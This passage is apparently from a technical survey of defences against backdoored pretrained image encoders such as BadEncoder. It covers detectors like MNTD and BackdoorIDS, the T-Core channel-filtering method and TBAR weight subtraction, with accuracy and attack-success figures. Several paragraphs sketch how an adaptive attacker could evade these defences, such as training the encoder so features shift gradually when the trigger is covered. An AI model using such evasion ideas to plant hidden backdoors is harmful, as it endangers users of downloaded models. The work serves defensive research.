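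BadEncoder suggests that MNTD may have failed because the attack doesn't interfere with the training of the downstream classifier. MNTD was trained on example networks that were backdoored by poisoning the training data for the user's task, which teaches a network to connect a trigger directly with a label. A backdoor inherited from the encoder leaves the downstream classifier's training data and procedure unchanged, so MNTD may have learned to look for the wrong signs.

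Testing the encoder itself hardly helped. Jia and colleagues adapted MNTD to encoders and used BadEncoder's own algorithm to make the backdoored examples, but the average accuracy was only 0.52. The test included only six encoders, so it can't show much about accuracy in general. The defender also had advantages most users lack, having trained 200 clean encoders with access to 2% of the pretraining data and knowing which attack to expect. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that more examples might improve the detector. According to *BackdoorIDS*, DECREE, another method for checking encoders, also relies on pretraining data. It reconstructs a possible trigger from a subset of those data and judges the encoder by the trigger's size.

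PatchGuard tries to guarantee correct predictions even when someone adds a patch to the image, by limiting the influence of any small group of features. With this defence, BadEncoder's attack success rate fell to 56.34% on GTSRB, 59.89% on SVHN and 46.46% on STL10. But the certified accuracy, the share of images for which PatchGuard could guarantee a correct label, was 0% on all three datasets.

Jia and colleagues suspect that the guarantee is too pessimistic because it allows for a different patch on every image, while a backdoor uses the same patch on all of them. The encoder's architecture may also be unsuitable for PatchGuard, which assumes that each feature depends on a small part of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a few features. But in a standard ResNet18 with 32 × 32 images, the last features can depend on the whole image.

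### Building a classifier from trusted parts

T-Core, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, finds training images and encoder channels that seem trustworthy and builds the classifier from those, without trying to identify the backdoor. A channel is one of the filters whose outputs make up a layer. The four-stage method assumes that the user's images might be poisoned as well as the encoder, and that she has no other clean data.

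1. **Select trusted samples.** The user trains a head on the frozen encoder and records each image's activations at three layers: the encoder's output and the first two layers of the head. Within each class, she clusters the images at every layer and keeps those that are always in the largest cluster. For each remaining image, she finds the 50 nearest neighbours at each layer and counts the ones from its own class that appear at all three. The 1% of each class with the most consistent neighbours become the trusted seed.

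2. **Expand the clean set.** She trains a head to fit the remaining images while also fitting random wrong labels on the trusted ones. This damages what the head knows about ordinary images but affects poisoned ones less, so the images with the highest loss are very likely to be clean. She adds the top 5% and repeats until the trusted set reaches 10% or 20% of the data (Zhang and colleagues give both figures).

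3. **Filter the encoder's channels.** She first trains the encoder's normalisation parameters to make the classifier worse, until its accuracy on the training data falls below 20%. Then she fixes them and gives every channel a multiplier between 0 and 1, which she trains to recover accuracy on the trusted images. Channels that help the recovery keep high multipliers. The 10% with the lowest multipliers in each layer count as untrusted.

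4. **Train from the trusted parts.** She restores the original encoder, gives the untrusted channels and the head random new weights, and trains only these on the trusted images. She gradually adds other images that the classifier finds easy, then switches to a stricter test that tries to separate difficult clean images from poisoned ones. Training stops when the trusted set reaches 90% of the data.

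T-Core's final stage trains less than 10% of the encoder's parameters, so the method is a form of partial unfreezing. It selects channels throughout the encoder by how much they contribute to the user's task, rather than selecting layers by position.

### How well T-Core works on poisoned encoders

A user who trusts her own images can skip the stages that detect poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this case separately. They used clean data to filter the channels, then trained either the head alone or the head and the untrusted channels. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and ASR for BadEncoder.

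| Pretraining data and user's task | No defence | Filter, then train head only | Filter, then train head and reset channels | Complete T-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, STL10 | 76.58% / 98.51% | 64.46% / 0.01% | 76.26% / 0.90% | 55.23% / 4.29% |
| CIFAR10, GTSRB | 80.77% / 99.63% | 63.70% / 1.12% | 90.07% / 0.43% | 90.86% / 3.90% |
| CIFAR10, SVHN | 65.35% / 97.56% | 64.64% / 3.49% | 92.20% / 2.82% | 85.93% / 3.76% |
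| STL10, CIFAR10 | 70.57% / 98.93% | 61.09% / 1.36% | 66.59% / 2.92% | 60.65% / 5.22% |
| STL10, GTSRB | 70.83% / 98.99% | 53.14% / 0.12% | 88.22% / 1.98% | 87.08% / 4.93% |
| STL10, SVHN | 64.89% / 98.98% | 62.07% / 3.15% | 86.99% / 3.26% | 86.76% / 6.09% |

All three versions nearly eliminated the attack. The head-only version comes closest to repairing a frozen encoder, since the user removes a tenth of the channels and changes nothing else in the encoder. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 17.7 points. Training replacement channels recovered most of the loss on STL10 and CIFAR10, and made the classifier far more accurate than the original on traffic signs and house numbers. Some of this gain is unrelated to security, because the original classifier relied entirely on features that didn't suit those tasks.

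The complete method was much less accurate on STL10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, of which T-Core uses at most 4,500 images. That can't be the only reason, because accuracy also fell on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images. Comparison with the previous column suggests that much of the loss comes from treating the user's data as untrusted. If only the encoder is poisoned, the user doesn't need that protection but would still lose the accuracy.

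T-Core also worked against the other four encoder attacks, leaving an ASR of at most 6.47%. On a vision transformer, it lowered BadEncoder's ASR from 98.79% to 0.26%, but also lowered accuracy from 60.33% to 56.46%. These results don't fully establish that the filter finds the backdoor's channels. Resetting a random tenth of the channels might also disrupt the trigger, and comparing the two would show how much the selection adds.

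The complete procedure took 1,102 seconds for 50,000 CIFAR10 images and a ResNet18 encoder, with peak GPU memory of 5,312 MB. Filtering the channels took 106 of those seconds and used 3,484 MB. The overall requirements are modest, but greater than those for training a head on stored feature vectors, because the user has to run the encoder repeatedly and send gradients back through it. This is true even though the normalisation parameters and the multipliers each make up less than 1% of the encoder's size.

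Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who poisoned the user's dataset with full knowledge of T-Core's sample selection. The attacker designed a trigger that made images resemble trusted examples of the target class at several layers. The ASR was 5.65% when the trigger could change each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255, 13.42% at 8, and 21.49% at 12. At 16, T-Core accepted 38 poisoned images into its trusted seed, which raised the ASR to 92.52%. The experiment shows that the selection stage can fail, but it doesn't test the attacker who matters most to someone with clean data and a poisoned encoder. That attacker could try to route the trigger through channels that ordinary images need, so that the filter keeps them.

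### Why other defences struggled with a frozen encoder

Zhang and colleagues found that many existing defences rely on effects that occur only when the whole network is trained. Methods for finding poisoned training images often look for a separate cluster in the features. Such a cluster can form when users train a whole network on poisoned data, but a frozen encoder's features don't change, so poisoned images stay mixed with clean ones. On CIFAR10, the best of six detectors lowered the attack success rate of a BadNets attack on the user's dataset only from 92.21% to 59.24%. If the user's data is clean, these methods have no poisoned images to find, even when the encoder is poisoned.

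Other defences rely on networks learning backdoor examples faster than clean ones. With a pretrained encoder, the head learned both quickly, and for the Blended attack it learned the clean images faster. A defence that suppresses whatever the head learns first can therefore discard useful data.

A third approach, channel Lipschitz pruning, needs no data. It uses the weights to calculate an upper limit on how strongly each channel could react to a change in its input, then removes the channels with the highest limits. These limits correlated with how much the trigger actually changed each channel in a BadNets classifier trained from scratch, but not in an encoder carrying DRUPE. Zhang and colleagues tried about 100 thresholds and found none that gave both high accuracy and a low ASR, because removing more channels lowered both.

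Repairing only the head with a clean subset also failed. When the attacker had poisoned GTSRB, a fine-tuning method called FT-SAM, using a tenth of the clean data, reduced the classifier's accuracy from around 80% to around 20%.

### Catching triggered images when they arrive

A user can leave the encoder and head unchanged and reject suspicious inputs. *BackdoorIDS* describes a detector that needs only the encoder and the image being checked. It relies on a working trigger dominating the features. Covering other parts of a triggered image should hardly change its feature vector, but once enough of the trigger is hidden, the vector should jump towards that of a clean image. A clean image's features should change more gradually as it is covered.

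The detector divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and covers the 256 patches one by one in random order. It computes a feature vector after each step but keeps only the first three quarters of the sequence, since the features of clean images also change abruptly when very little remains visible. It uses the first five vectors to calculate an average cosine distance P, then clusters all the vectors it kept with a radius of s·P, where s is a fixed scaling factor. It flags the image as triggered if there is more than one cluster.

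On a 32 × 32 image, each patch is 2 × 2 pixels, and BadEncoder's square trigger fills 25 patches. After 128 random steps, the detector will have covered half of the trigger on average. If the backdoor stops working around then, the jump falls well within the detector's 192 steps.

The user doesn't need to know the trigger, the target class or the pretraining data, but someone has to choose s. A smaller value catches more triggered images but raises more false alarms. The right value depends on the encoder, because the early clean vectors are less spread out in large models such as CLIP. The user can measure false alarms on her own clean images, but without triggered examples she can't measure how many attacks the detector misses. A clean photograph might also cause a false alarm if its main object is small enough for the mask to hide.

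Each prediction needs about 190 extra runs of the encoder, which may be acceptable for an occasional medical image but not for video. Zhang and colleagues leave this kind of defence out of their main comparison, partly because it takes so much computation and partly because the classifier itself stays backdoored. They tested two older detectors that examine the classifier's predictions, and neither was better than chance against BadEncoder. SCALE-UP flagged 33.60% of triggered images and 37.00% of clean ones, while IBD-PSC flagged 3.76% and 4.59%. The newer detector avoids this weakness by examining the encoder's features instead of the head's output.

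*BackdoorIDS* reports better results than earlier detectors across several attacks and encoder types, and robustness to image noise and JPEG compression. But noise and compression are accidental changes, and an attacker who knows the method could target its assumption that the features jump when the trigger is covered. During training, the attacker could cover parts of the trigger and reward the encoder for moving the features gradually back to normal, which would make the jump smaller. This might weaken the backdoor when part of the trigger is hidden, but the attacker usually controls the whole image and can show the full trigger.

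### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, try to remove the backdoor from CLIP with arithmetic on its weights. Their method, TBAR, first makes the backdoor stronger. The user fine-tunes the backdoored model, with weights θ_b, on triggered images labelled as the target class. If the new weights are θ_b+t, the difference

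τ = θ_b+t − θ_b

is the trigger vector, an estimate of the direction in weight space that controls the backdoor. The repaired weights are

θ_b − α·τ

where the user chooses α by trying several values on a validation set. The subtraction removes the backdoor without much other damage only if the clean task barely depends on this direction. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested that condition by comparing the combined model's predictions with those of models that contained only the clean or the triggered part, and found a wide range of settings in which they agreed.

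Each vector was estimated from 2,000 triggered images, for three attacks and three datasets. The attack success rate fell from between 91.40% and 99.98% to at most 1.96%, and clean accuracy dropped by 1.1 to 3.8 percentage points. CLIP's text encoder stayed frozen while the image encoder changed. The backdoors came from poisoned fine-tuning data, so the results don't directly cover a new head trained on an encoder backdoored by an attack like BadEncoder.

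The main obstacle is that this version of the method requires the trigger and the target label, which a user might have after an incident but not when she downloads an encoder. For an unknown trigger, Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstruct a substitute from a small set of clean images. They report that this also removes backdoors and keeps over 90% of clean accuracy. The repair then depends on how good the reconstruction is. Neural Cleanse's failure on BadEncoder is a reason for caution, although it uses a different reconstruction method.

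Estimating the vector also requires gradients for the image encoder, so it needs about as much memory as ordinary fine-tuning, but it uses far fewer images than CLIP's pretraining. A vector estimated from a backdoored ImageNet model also worked on CIFAR100 and SUN397 models infected with the same kind of attack, even though the SUN397 model had a different target label. A security team could therefore estimate and publish a vector for a known backdoor, and a user with a matching model would only have to subtract it.

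The three attacks in these tests, BadNets, Blended and WaNet, all predate the method, so none was designed to resist it. An attacker trying to resist it could train the trigger to depend on the same weights as the clean task, much as P-Trojan does for language models. Subtracting the trigger vector would then also reduce the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs.
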